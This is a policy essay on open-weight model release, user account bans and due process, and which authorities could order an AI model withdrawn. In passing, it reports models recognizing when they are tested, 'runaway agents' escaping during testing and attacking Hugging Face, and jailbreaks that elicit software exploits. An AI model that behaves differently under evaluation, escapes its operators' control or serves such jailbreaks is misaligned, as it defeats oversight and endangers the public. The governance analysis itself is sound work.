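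*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which looks for a middle path on open weights, urges developers to invest in built-in safeguards but describes them as early-stage. Anthropic has worked with AE Studio on a training method that Amodei thinks could make open models safer. For now, built-in safeguards are good at stopping casual misuse and accidents, but a competent group can usually remove them.

### Tiers, delays and tests

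Even if built-in safeguards are weak, a developer can still decide which models to publish and when. Under a tiered system, developers would publish ordinary models freely and hold back only those above some level of dangerous ability. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but would exempt weaker ones, such as those from startups and universities. Buytaert, who supports open weights, would let a government block a release only if there is clear evidence that the model would make a catastrophe much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous, but he expected one eventually.

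The second condition is hard to meet when several countries build capable models. An American ban achieves little if a Chinese company publishes a similar model a month later. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would cooperate on preventing biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

Tests for open models also have to cover more than tests for hosted ones. The tester should retrain the model to be harmful and then measure what it can do, because somebody will retrain it that way after release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. This is a bigger problem for open models, because a developer that has published the weights can't act on what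 the tests missed.

A developer that delays publishing a model's weights can host the model first, watch for misuse in real use, and publish only if nothing serious turns up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious fault, and each month of hosted use has a one-in-three chance of revealing the fault if it exists. After six months without trouble, the chance of a hidden fault falls to about 1%. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 12 days after releasing the model, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). On the same assumptions, 12 days without trouble would reduce the chance only to about 9%.

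These numbers somewhat overstate the benefit of delay. Attackers may wait to misuse a model until they can download it and its developer can no longer watch them. Some dangers also appear only after retraining, so ordinary hosted use would not reveal them. Letting customers retrain the model through the developer's interface would help reveal these dangers, as long as the developer monitors what customers do with the retrained model.

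Developers could also release part of a model and run the rest on their own servers, which would let them keep the ability to shut it off for longer. This is slow because the two parts have to exchange data for every piece of output, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Encrypting the whole model is even less practical. Casper and colleagues found that current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and leading models are thousands of times larger.

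Delay also makes researchers and small companies wait, and it leaves the developer with all four powers over the model in the meantime. A tiered system has the same drawbacks for the strongest models, which are the ones that Howard and Buterin least want a small group to control. It would give a hospital or a startup real independence with an ordinary model but would do little to prevent a coup.

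How long a delay should last depends on the danger. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. A gap of that length gives defenders time to repair many software flaws before attackers can download similar tools, but it is much too short to install air filters in the world's buildings.

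## What protection should users have when a provider cuts them off?

Even if good open-weight models are available, many people and businesses will keep using hosted models, whose providers can close their accounts. On April 17, 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, a company with more than 60 Claude accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), Anthropic emailed Belo about a breach of its usage policy without identifying the breach, and Belo could object only through a Google Form. Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, complained on X. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, apparently because the ban had been a false alarm.

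Belo's staff relied on the links they had set up between Claude and other software, their saved instructions and their past conversations. They could have asked a rival's chatbot new questions that afternoon, but they would have had to rebuild everything else. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic acted because of the form or the bad publicity. Other users reported waiting months for an answer to the same form, and most people can't attract press coverage.

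### Due process without a government

Due process is the fair procedure a government owes people before it takes away their liberty or property. The US Constitution does not impose this duty on private companies, so an AI provider owes its users only what its contract and ordinary law require. As a standard for a private service, due process has six parts:

- published rules, so that people know in advance what could cost them their account
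- notice that the provider has acted or is about to act
- reasons, meaning the rule and the conduct that broke it
- a chance to answer with evidence
- review by someone who did not make the original decision
- a remedy for mistakes, such as restored access, saved data or money

Belo had a set of published rules, a notice and eventually a remedy. But the provider gave it no reasons, so it had no real chance to answer the accusation.

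### What the contracts promise

The table compares the rules for personal accounts, using OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. The grounds listed for Google come from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a ban | A breach, a legal duty, or use that could harm OpenAI or anyone else | A suspected breach or a legal duty | A serious or repeated breach, a legal duty, or conduct that Google reasonably believes caused harm or liability |
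| Warning | None promised | None promised | Google notifies users of confirmed violations, and repeated ones may lead to restrictions |
| Appeal | Through the support team | Through a form, after logging in to the banned account | Through a link in the notice |
| Deadline for a decision | None | None | None |
| Data after a ban | No promise of access | Users can export it, with limits for some violations | The AI policy does not cover it |

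OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to warn people before closing a free account that nobody has used for a year, but neither promises to warn a paying customer it suspects of breaking its terms. Anthropic can also end a paid subscription for any other reason if it refunds the unused part, but a customer it bans for breaking its terms gets no refund.

Google's stated approach is the most gradual, but its restrictions can extend to a person's whole Google account, which may hold years of email and photographs. The notice may also be vague. *Appeal of Term violation*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes an error message that gave "violation of Terms of Service" as the reason and invited an appeal. The user had connected a Google login to OpenClaw, an outside agent program, and guessed that this was the cause.

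Appeals are fairly new. OpenAI added an appeal mechanism to its terms in November 2023, according to *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (Bai, 2023). Anthropic's help page, *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, says that replies are taking longer than normal and describes a button that members of a suspended organization can use to request a review. Banned users can download their data without contacting Anthropic, but its consumer terms allow it to delete the data.

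Businesses appear to get more protection. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company must give 30 days' notice before ending a contract over a serious breach, and the customer can use that time to fix the breach. But Anthropic can suspend access immediately if it reasonably believes that the customer, or anyone using the customer's product, has broken its usage policy. It need only make "reasonable efforts" to give written notice of a suspension, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. A customer's work can therefore stop the same day, even though its contract is still in force.

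### The Russian passports

In October 2026, several Claude users complained that Anthropic had banned them after they verified their identity. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that verification required an identity document and a face scan, and that the bans came immediately after the users uploaded Russian passports. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia.

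Anthropic told a user in Georgia that its systems had found "a large number of signals" of usage policy violations and that its team had confirmed them, but it did not identify the violations. Another user's appeal failed. Anthropic's published policy lists the countries where people may use Claude and does not mention citizenship.

These are the users' own accounts, and Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published them. Some of the bans may have been correct, since Anthropic had reportedly been blocking people who hid their location to use Claude from unsupported countries. Some Chinese passport holders passed the check, although Claude is not available in China. But if Anthropic was banning Russian citizens wherever they lived, it was applying an unpublished rule. If it was treating passports as evidence of residence, the man in New Zealand could have sent his visa if anyone had told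 him that residence was the issue.

### What the ban figures can't tell us

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives totals for the first half of 2026, and the company published similar figures for earlier periods.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
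| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals about 25-fold. These figures include bans for breaching the usage policy, the consumer or business terms, and the rules on supported countries. When Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, it mentioned only the usage policy, so the later totals may cover more kinds of breach. The totals also count accounts rather than people, so a spammer who opens a thousand accounts can add a thousand bans.

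The 10.6% reversal rate covers only the roughly 3.5% of banned accounts that led to an appeal, so it does not measure how many of all the bans were mistakes. The people who appealed were probably more likely than the rest to be innocent. Dividing the reversals by all the bans gives 0.37%, which is no better as an error rate because it treats everyone who did not appeal as guilty, when some innocent people will have given up or opened an account with a rival. Anthropic judges the appeals itself, so it may uphold some of its own mistakes and forgive some real breaches. It may also decide an appeal in a later period than the ban, so the reversals and bans counted in one period may not involve the same accounts.

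An outside reviewer could estimate the error rate by examining a random sample of bans, whether or not the users appealed. If the reviewer found 20 mistakes in a sample of 1,000, the error rate would be about 2%, plus or minus roughly one percentage point. Two percent of 11.4 million bans would be 228,000 wrongly closed accounts, more than five times the number Anthropic restored.

### European rules for platforms and search engines

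The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of some online services most of the six parts of due process. The duties depend on the kind of service:

- A hosting service, which stores material for its users, must give reasons when it removes that material or suspends an account because the material is illegal or breaks its terms. It must state the facts, the rule, whether it used automated tools, and how to object. It need not do this for high-volume, deceptive commercial material such as spam.
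- An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads users' material to the public, as social networks do. Except for small companies, platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and software alone may not decide them. Users can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. It should normally decide within 90 days, but its decision does not bind either side.

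The EU's Digital Services Act may require a chatbot provider to give reasons for cutting a user off, because the provider stores the user's private conversations. The Act's rules on complaints and outside disputes probably don't apply, because the provider doesn't spread those conversations to the public. The duty to give reasons concerns what a user wrote or uploaded, so a provider that bans someone for living in a country it doesn't serve may not owe an explanation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accepts that the Act covers some aspects of Claude.ai but not others.

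On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Legal scholars had debated whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links could count as one, and Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued that it could. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says OpenAI will have to assess the risks of ChatGPT's search function, submit it to independent audits, publish reports and give researchers data.

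These duties could reveal a pattern of bad bans, but they don't give a banned user a way to appeal. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that they also cover only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. The Commission's classification therefore does little for someone who loses an account used mainly for programming. Classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have made the complaint rules apply, but Stan notes that it would also have given OpenAI a shield against liability.

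### American contract and consumer law

A banned user in the United States depends mainly on the contract, which the provider wrote. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard American terms are governed by California law, under which every contract includes a duty of good faith. A court could use that duty against a company that banned someone out of spite, but courts rarely let it override a power that the contract plainly grants.

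A user who wins a claim against a provider might not recover much. OpenAI's terms limit what it owes a customer to the past 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, and Anthropic uses the same formula with six months. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover up to $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, unless a court set the limit aside. OpenAI also excludes lost profits and data, which are the main losses when an account closes. Its customers must use private arbitration or a small claims court unless they opt out within 30 days of opening the account, and they can't bring a class action. Anthropic requires consumers to sue in San Francisco courts.

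Consumer protection law could do more, because a regulator can act for many users at once. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, which ConductAtlas suggests might include enforcing rules inconsistently or without adequate notice. A company that advertised an appeal but never read the forms would be easier to pursue, because it would have promised a review it did not provide. No American law clearly requires an AI company to explain a ban.

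### Borrowing from social media

Civil society groups and academics wrote the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 for social networks that remove posts and suspend accounts, and expanded them in 2021. Under the original principles, companies should publish how much they remove and how many accounts they suspend. They should tell each affected user which rule applied, what material broke it and how they found that material. They should also offer an appeal to a person who was not involved in the original decision, let the user add information, and explain the result.

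An AI company could adopt most of this now. Anthropic's figures go some way toward meeting the part on numbers, but its notices to Belo and the user in Georgia fell well short of the part on reasons.

However, a social network can usually point to the post that broke a rule, and others can look at it and disagree. AI conversations are private, and the evidence may be a pattern across hundreds of them. No single request would have explained Anthropic's ban on the hackers of September 2025, because each one looked legitimate. A social network can also delete one post and leave the account open. An AI provider can likewise block one answer, which does not by itself count as a violation under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, but blocking won't stop someone who keeps trying new wordings. Belo's staff also lost the tools they worked with, rather than an audience, as a suspended Facebook user would.

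### Warning attackers

Providers sometimes have good reason to withhold advance notice or a detailed explanation when they cut off a user. An attacker who gets a week's notice can finish the attack or copy everything useful before the account closes. Detailed reasons also help attackers learn how the provider detects them. A group with 100 accounts could make slightly different requests from each, compare the notices and work out which wording escapes detection.

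This argument is strongest against explaining how a violation was detected and much weaker against naming the rule. Anthropic already publishes a long list of forbidden uses. Telling a user that it suspects fraud, or an account opened from an unsupported country, would show an innocent person what evidence to send while revealing very little to a real offender. Secrecy served even less purpose in the passport cases, because the users already knew which document had triggered the ban.

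There are exceptions. For example, a spy who learns that the provider suspects hacking may abandon other accounts that investigators are still watching. In such a case, the provider could withhold even the rule for a fixed time, as long as a second person at the company approves the delay and records why.

A leading AI company can afford to have staff review every appeal carefully, even if it bans too many accounts to review each ban that way. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, but received only 398,000 appeals over the whole six months. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 100,000 hours, or roughly 100 full-time staff over that period. A startup with a popular chatbot might need a simpler process.

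### Suspending first or warning first

The procedure for cutting off a user should depend on how much harm could happen during a notice period. If waiting could cause severe harm, the provider should suspend the user immediately and have a person review the decision soon afterward. For lesser breaches, it should give notice first.

Suppose a provider thinks there is a 50% chance that a customer is breaking into a hospital's network. If the suspicion is right, each extra day of access will do $1 million of damage. If it is wrong, the customer is a security firm that the hospital hired to test its defenses, and the firm will lose $10,000 for each day without the model. Giving a week's notice would cause an average of 0.5 × 7 × $1 million, or $3.5 million, of damage. Immediate suspension with a one-day review would cause an average loss of 0.5 × $10,000, or $5,000.

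Clearly, the provider should suspend the account. It should tell the customer that it suspects unauthorized access to computers, without describing the evidence, and preserve the customer's data. Within 24 hours, someone who did not order the suspension should review the evidence and anything the customer has sent. The security firm can send its contract with the hospital and be back at work the next day. If the review took 30 days instead, the average cost to the firm would rise to $150,000. Suspension would still be right, but the provider would be at fault for most of that loss because of its delay.

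Suppose a freelance programmer has connected a subscription to an outside tool that the provider's terms forbid. The provider is certain of this, and the tool uses an extra $20 of computing a day. The programmer would lose $500 a day without the account. A notice that names the tool and allows seven days to disconnect it would cost the provider at most $140, and probably less, since most people would comply the same afternoon. An immediate ban would cost the programmer more than that on the first day. Suspending first would be wrong here because waiting does so little harm, even though the provider is surer of its facts than it was in the hospital case, where suspending first was right.

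In cases between these, a provider can restrict part of an account, for example by blocking cybersecurity requests while the customer continues to write letters and analyze sales. Anthropic's policy already lets it warn users or limit their access. ConductAtlas records that the company added warnings as an option in the version that took effect on November 12, 2026. The policy does not commit Anthropic to taking any particular step first.

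Some minor offenders should not get advance notice either. Someone who opened an account an hour ago with a stolen credit card has no work to lose and will use the notice period to run up a bill. So notice should go to people with an established account or a verified identity, who are also the people a wrongful ban harms most.

The main weakness of a graded system is that the provider decides which breaches are severe, and it will be tempted to classify doubtful cases as severe because suspending first is easier. A short published list of severe breaches would help, such as weapons that could kill many people, child sexual abuse, attacks in progress and threats of imminent violence. The provider could publish the number of immediate suspensions separately, with the share it reversed, and let an outside reviewer sample them. If half of these suspensions turned out to be mistakes, the provider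 would have to explain why.

When one employee's requests raise an alarm, a provider should normally suspend only that employee's account and contact the company's administrator, unless the administrator is a suspect or the whole company seems to be a front. If a single account set off the false alarm at Belo, this approach would have let everyone else there keep working that Friday.

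## Who besides the developer could decide when a model is withdrawn?

The developer of a hosted model has to carry out any withdrawal, because it or its cloud partners run the servers, but someone else can have the authority to order or forbid it. The US government improvised that authority from export-control law in June 2026. Since August, the European Commission has had a power designed for this purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed new arrangements for the United States, and so has Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

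The speeds in this table are estimates, since nobody has yet used most of these arrangements to withdraw a model.

| Arrangement | Who can order a withdrawal | Who can block it | Evidence needed | Speed | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone, under a published safety framework | Its executives | Nobody outside | Whatever the framework says | Hours | Overlooking faults that are expensive to correct |
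| EU AI Act | The European Commission | EU courts | A "necessary and appropriate" measure, or an apparent breach in urgent cases | Days at best, probably months | Leniency toward companies it depends on for information, or pressure on foreign ones |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The developer | Nobody outside | The developer's own framework | As fast as the developer chooses | Promising very little |
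| Amodei's proposal | A court, at an agency's request | The court | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of serious risk | Days, with provisional orders | Choosing friendly evaluators |
| Toner's agency | Not specified | Not specified | Regular assessments inside each company | Depends on its legal powers | Officials growing too close to the companies |
| A panel of several parties | An agreed number of members | Members who refuse to vote for it | A standard set in advance | Hours, if members are on call | Deadlock or collusion |

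### The developer alone

As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a developer with a safety framework commits in advance to certain precautions if its models reach specified levels of dangerous ability. The developer therefore makes part of the decision to withdraw a model before it has customers who would be disappointed.

Since the June order, Anthropic has said it is creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It has also promised that if attackers were using a jailbreak to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, it would begin deploying protections as soon as it had confirmed the problem's severity. But Anthropic judges the severity itself, and the protections need not include withdrawing the model.

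Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that every sport separates the referee from the players. But an outside body deciding when to withdraw a model would know less than its developer. The developer can test a reported jailbreak within hours and see how many people have used it, while the outside body has to ask for that information.

### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

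In 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Before training a very large model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, companies renting out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down a customer's training, and the state's Attorney General would have enforced the bill.

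TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models* calls SB 1047 an attempt to create "government-accessible kill switches". That is misleading, because developers' duty to build a switch doesn't give officials the right to use it. The duty would still have had some value, since OpenAI might have discovered before September 2026 how slowly it could stop a misbehaving agent. But it would not have helped in June, when OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop a test.

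Three later state laws deal with disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template shared by all three. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California shortens the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* reports the same rule for Illinois.

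Illinois also requires yearly outside audits from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

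These laws can support a withdrawal indirectly. If a developer's framework promises to withdraw any model above a certain level of risk, California can penalize the developer for breaking the promise. Developers can avoid the penalty by promising less. The reporting deadlines are also too long to help in the first days of an emergency, since a company in New York that discovers an incident at 6 p.m. on a Friday can wait until 6 p.m. on Monday to report it.

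### The European Commission's power to recall

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, including those behind all the leading chatbots. Under the Act's *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article sets no similar test for this much harsher step, except that every measure must be necessary and appropriate.

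The Commission "requests" these measures, but it can fine a developer that does not comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) says its AI Office prefers to begin with talks but may use its formal powers if talks are not enough. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the developer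 appears to have broken the Act. A company facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, but the provision on urgent orders mentions no such period.

That finding could still be an obstacle, because a model can be dangerous without any obvious breach. A developer may have tested it carefully and met all its duties, then learned of a jailbreak that nobody had anticipated. Article 93 also contains nothing about interim orders, so a developer might argue in court that a procedural regulation can't create them.

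In the autumn of 2026, the Commission issued a public warning soon after gaining its new powers, but then moved more slowly. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), to more than 30 companies (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Asked about OpenAI's runaway agents on September 11, a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In late November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By then, researchers, campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament had urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including removal from the market.

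The AI Office has few staff for this work. Christoph cites a recommendation that it should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The campaigners also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The office could easily become too trusting, because it needs the companies' cooperation to learn anything.

An EU order would also remove a model only from the European market, so an attacker could still connect to it through another country. The order may not cover models that are not on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing. This matters for the attack on Hugging Face because most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model.

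### Amodei's testing regime and Toner's agency

In June 2026, two days before the US government's order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating leading AI models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

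Under Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), which presents some details as options, an agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

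Several of the options are meant to restrain the agency. It would have to sue, and a judge would decide. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could get a provisional order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and it could not act on its own opinion of the risk.

This last restriction would make a politically motivated order harder, but it would also slow the response to a new fault. If a security company discovered a dangerous jailbreak, the agency would have no grounds to act until the developer or an official evaluator had confirmed the risk, and a reluctant developer could delay. Keeping an evaluator on call to make a short emergency finding would solve most of this problem.

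Anthropic acknowledges that companies might choose the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign good ones at random. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios predicted that critics would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The rules would apply only to developers that use very large amounts of computing power and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. Startups would therefore be exempt, which weakens the accusation but also means that a small company could release a dangerous model without any of these checks.

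OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, and that most of the institutions the plan needs do not exist yet. Anthropic's plan has the same gap, and the company concedes that there is no mature industry of independent evaluators.

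Toner told Axios that neither companies nor the government should have full control. She wants a government agency with enough technical skill to discuss in depth what companies are building, how they test it and how they manage the risks. She would combine it with outside audits and legal liability, and she considers the three state laws a good first step.

She disagrees with plans that make public release the main checkpoint. Companies are in a hurry to launch, so anyone testing a model before release will be under pressure to finish quickly. A model can also do damage before release if employees misuse it or an adversary steals it. She would have assessors examine the most capable models inside each company about every three months. Amodei's framework partly covers this by requiring risk reports every six months that include substantially riskier internal models.

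Toner did not say whether her agency could order a withdrawal. Her proposal would still help in an emergency, because officials who had examined a model a few weeks earlier could judge a new report about it much faster than officials who had not.

### Requiring several parties to agree

A developer, a regulator and an independent evaluator could each have a vote on withdrawing a model. Under Buterin's plan for AI chips, any one of three signatories could stop all the chips. A vote on withdrawing a model could instead require two or all three members to agree. Ryoji Morii, a consultant interviewed by TechRound, warned that shutdown power invites abuse if it is concentrated and is useless when people need it if it is spread too widely.

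A simple example shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose each member would mistakenly vote to withdraw a safe model 10% of the time and to leave a dangerous one running 30% of the time.

| Rule | Chance of withdrawing a safe model | Chance of leaving a dangerous model running |
|---|---|---|
| One party decides alone | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of three can order it | 27% | 3% |
| Two of three must agree | 3% | 22% |
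| All three must agree | 0.1% | 66% |
| The developer alone, or the other two together | 11% | 15% |

Requiring two of three votes to withdraw a model reduces both wrongful withdrawals and failures to withdraw a dangerous model, compared with a single decision-maker. Requiring all three votes nearly eliminates wrongful withdrawals but leaves a dangerous model running two times out of three. These figures assume the members err independently. If all three rely on the same faulty test from the developer, voting doesn't help, so at least one member needs separate access to the model.

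The panel should record when it received each piece of evidence, how each member voted and why. It could publish the record a month later, without the details of the jailbreak. With such a record, members of Congress would have known what standard the Commerce Department applied in June. The panel should also publish its decisions not to act. Otherwise, panel members will face public criticism only when they stop a model, and they will learn to leave models running.

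### A report on a Friday evening

At 6 p.m. on a Friday in San Francisco, a respected security company sends the developer of a widely used hosted model a recording of the model finding a previously unknown flaw in hospital software and writing a working attack. The company has repeated this ten times but doesn't know whether criminals have also found the prompt that causes it.

| | Developer alone | European Commission | Two of three panel members |
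|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | About 4 hours, if it decides to act | Several days | About 8 hours |
| Risk of a wrongful order | Low, because the developer loses money | Moderate, because officials can't quickly check the evidence | Low |
| Risk of no order | High | High in the first days | Moderate |

If the developer decides alone, its staff can repeat the test by 8 p.m. and search their records for other people using the prompt. They can block all cybersecurity requests within minutes and withdraw the model by 10 p.m. if that isn't enough. Or they can decide that weaker models could do the same thing, leave the model available and promise a better filter next week. They might be right, but nobody outside the company could check in time to make a difference.

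In Brussels it is already 3 a.m. on Saturday. The Commission has to find officials who understand the evidence, establish that the developer has probably broken the Act, and draft an order that will survive a court challenge. It could call the developer much sooner, and because it can impose large fines, a threat might be enough. But if the developer refuses, the model is likely to stay available through the weekend, and an eventual order would protect only the European market.

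Under the shared arrangement, the evaluator repeats the test on its own account by 10 p.m. The regulator's duty officer asks the developer whether a narrower filter would work. If two of the three are convinced by 2 a.m. that it would not work, the developer must withdraw the model for 72 hours, and a court must approve any extension. This assumes the members have trained staff on call every night, which would be expensive for an event that may never happen.

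### Does dividing authority cost too much time?

A panel takes longer to decide than one executive, but a fast decision saves no time if it leaves the model running. If a dangerous model stays up for another week (168 hours) when nobody orders its withdrawal, the numbers above imply that it remains available for an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 168, or about 53 hours, with the developer deciding alone. With two of three votes needed, the average is 0.78 × 8 + 0.22 × 168, or about 43 hours. The panel could deliberate for as long as 21 hours and still do slightly better than the developer alone.

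However, the average does not show how harmful a short delay can be. An attack on hospitals might do most of its damage in the first few hours, in which case the four hours the panel adds could matter most. So the developer should not need anyone's permission to stop its own model, and the others would have the power to stop it if the developer refuses. Under this rule, the last one in the voting table, the dangerous model would stay up for about 30 hours on average.

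This arrangement leads to more wrongful withdrawals, because the developer can still act alone. A developer could also declare a false emergency to pressure its customers. The panel can limit both problems by reviewing every withdrawal within a day or two and publishing its findings. It shouldn't normally force a company to keep serving a model, but an adverse report would help customers who sue.

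### Are governments the greater danger?

Some critics would accept a slower or less reliable response to keep governments out of these decisions. The June order strengthened their argument. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a widespread suspicion that senior US officials choose favorites for personal and political reasons. It quotes Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, who called the order a significant escalation in the politicization of AI. Governments also have powers that no AI company has, such as imprisoning people, so a government's abuse of a model could be much worse than a company's.

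The same government wants to prevent others from withdrawing models. Just Security quotes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that tells national security agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system they need for their missions "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". A week later, a government order cut allies off from Anthropic's models. If a hosted model served both the public and the military, officials could use the memorandum to block a withdrawal that everyone else needed.

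These are strong reasons not to give a minister or president sole control, but weaker reasons to leave the decision entirely to developers, because the US government has already shown it can get a model withdrawn without a special law. A law that listed the grounds for withdrawal, required equal treatment and involved a judge would give officials less freedom than they took in June, but only if it replaced the government's other ways of getting a model withdrawn. If Congress created Amodei's agency and left the export-control letter available, officials with weak evidence would send the letter instead.

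Dividing authority also can't protect people from a government that controls the other parties. Officials who license evaluators can refuse a license to one who disagrees with them, and a company that depends on government contracts may vote the way it thinks the government wants. Giving evaluators fixed terms, paying them from an industry fund and letting them publish dissents would make such control harder. TechRound also quotes a suggestion to give the power to an independent international body with no financial interest. One government would find it harder to control such a body, but governments would have to agree to obey it, and the United States is unlikely to let foreigners switch off a model its military uses.
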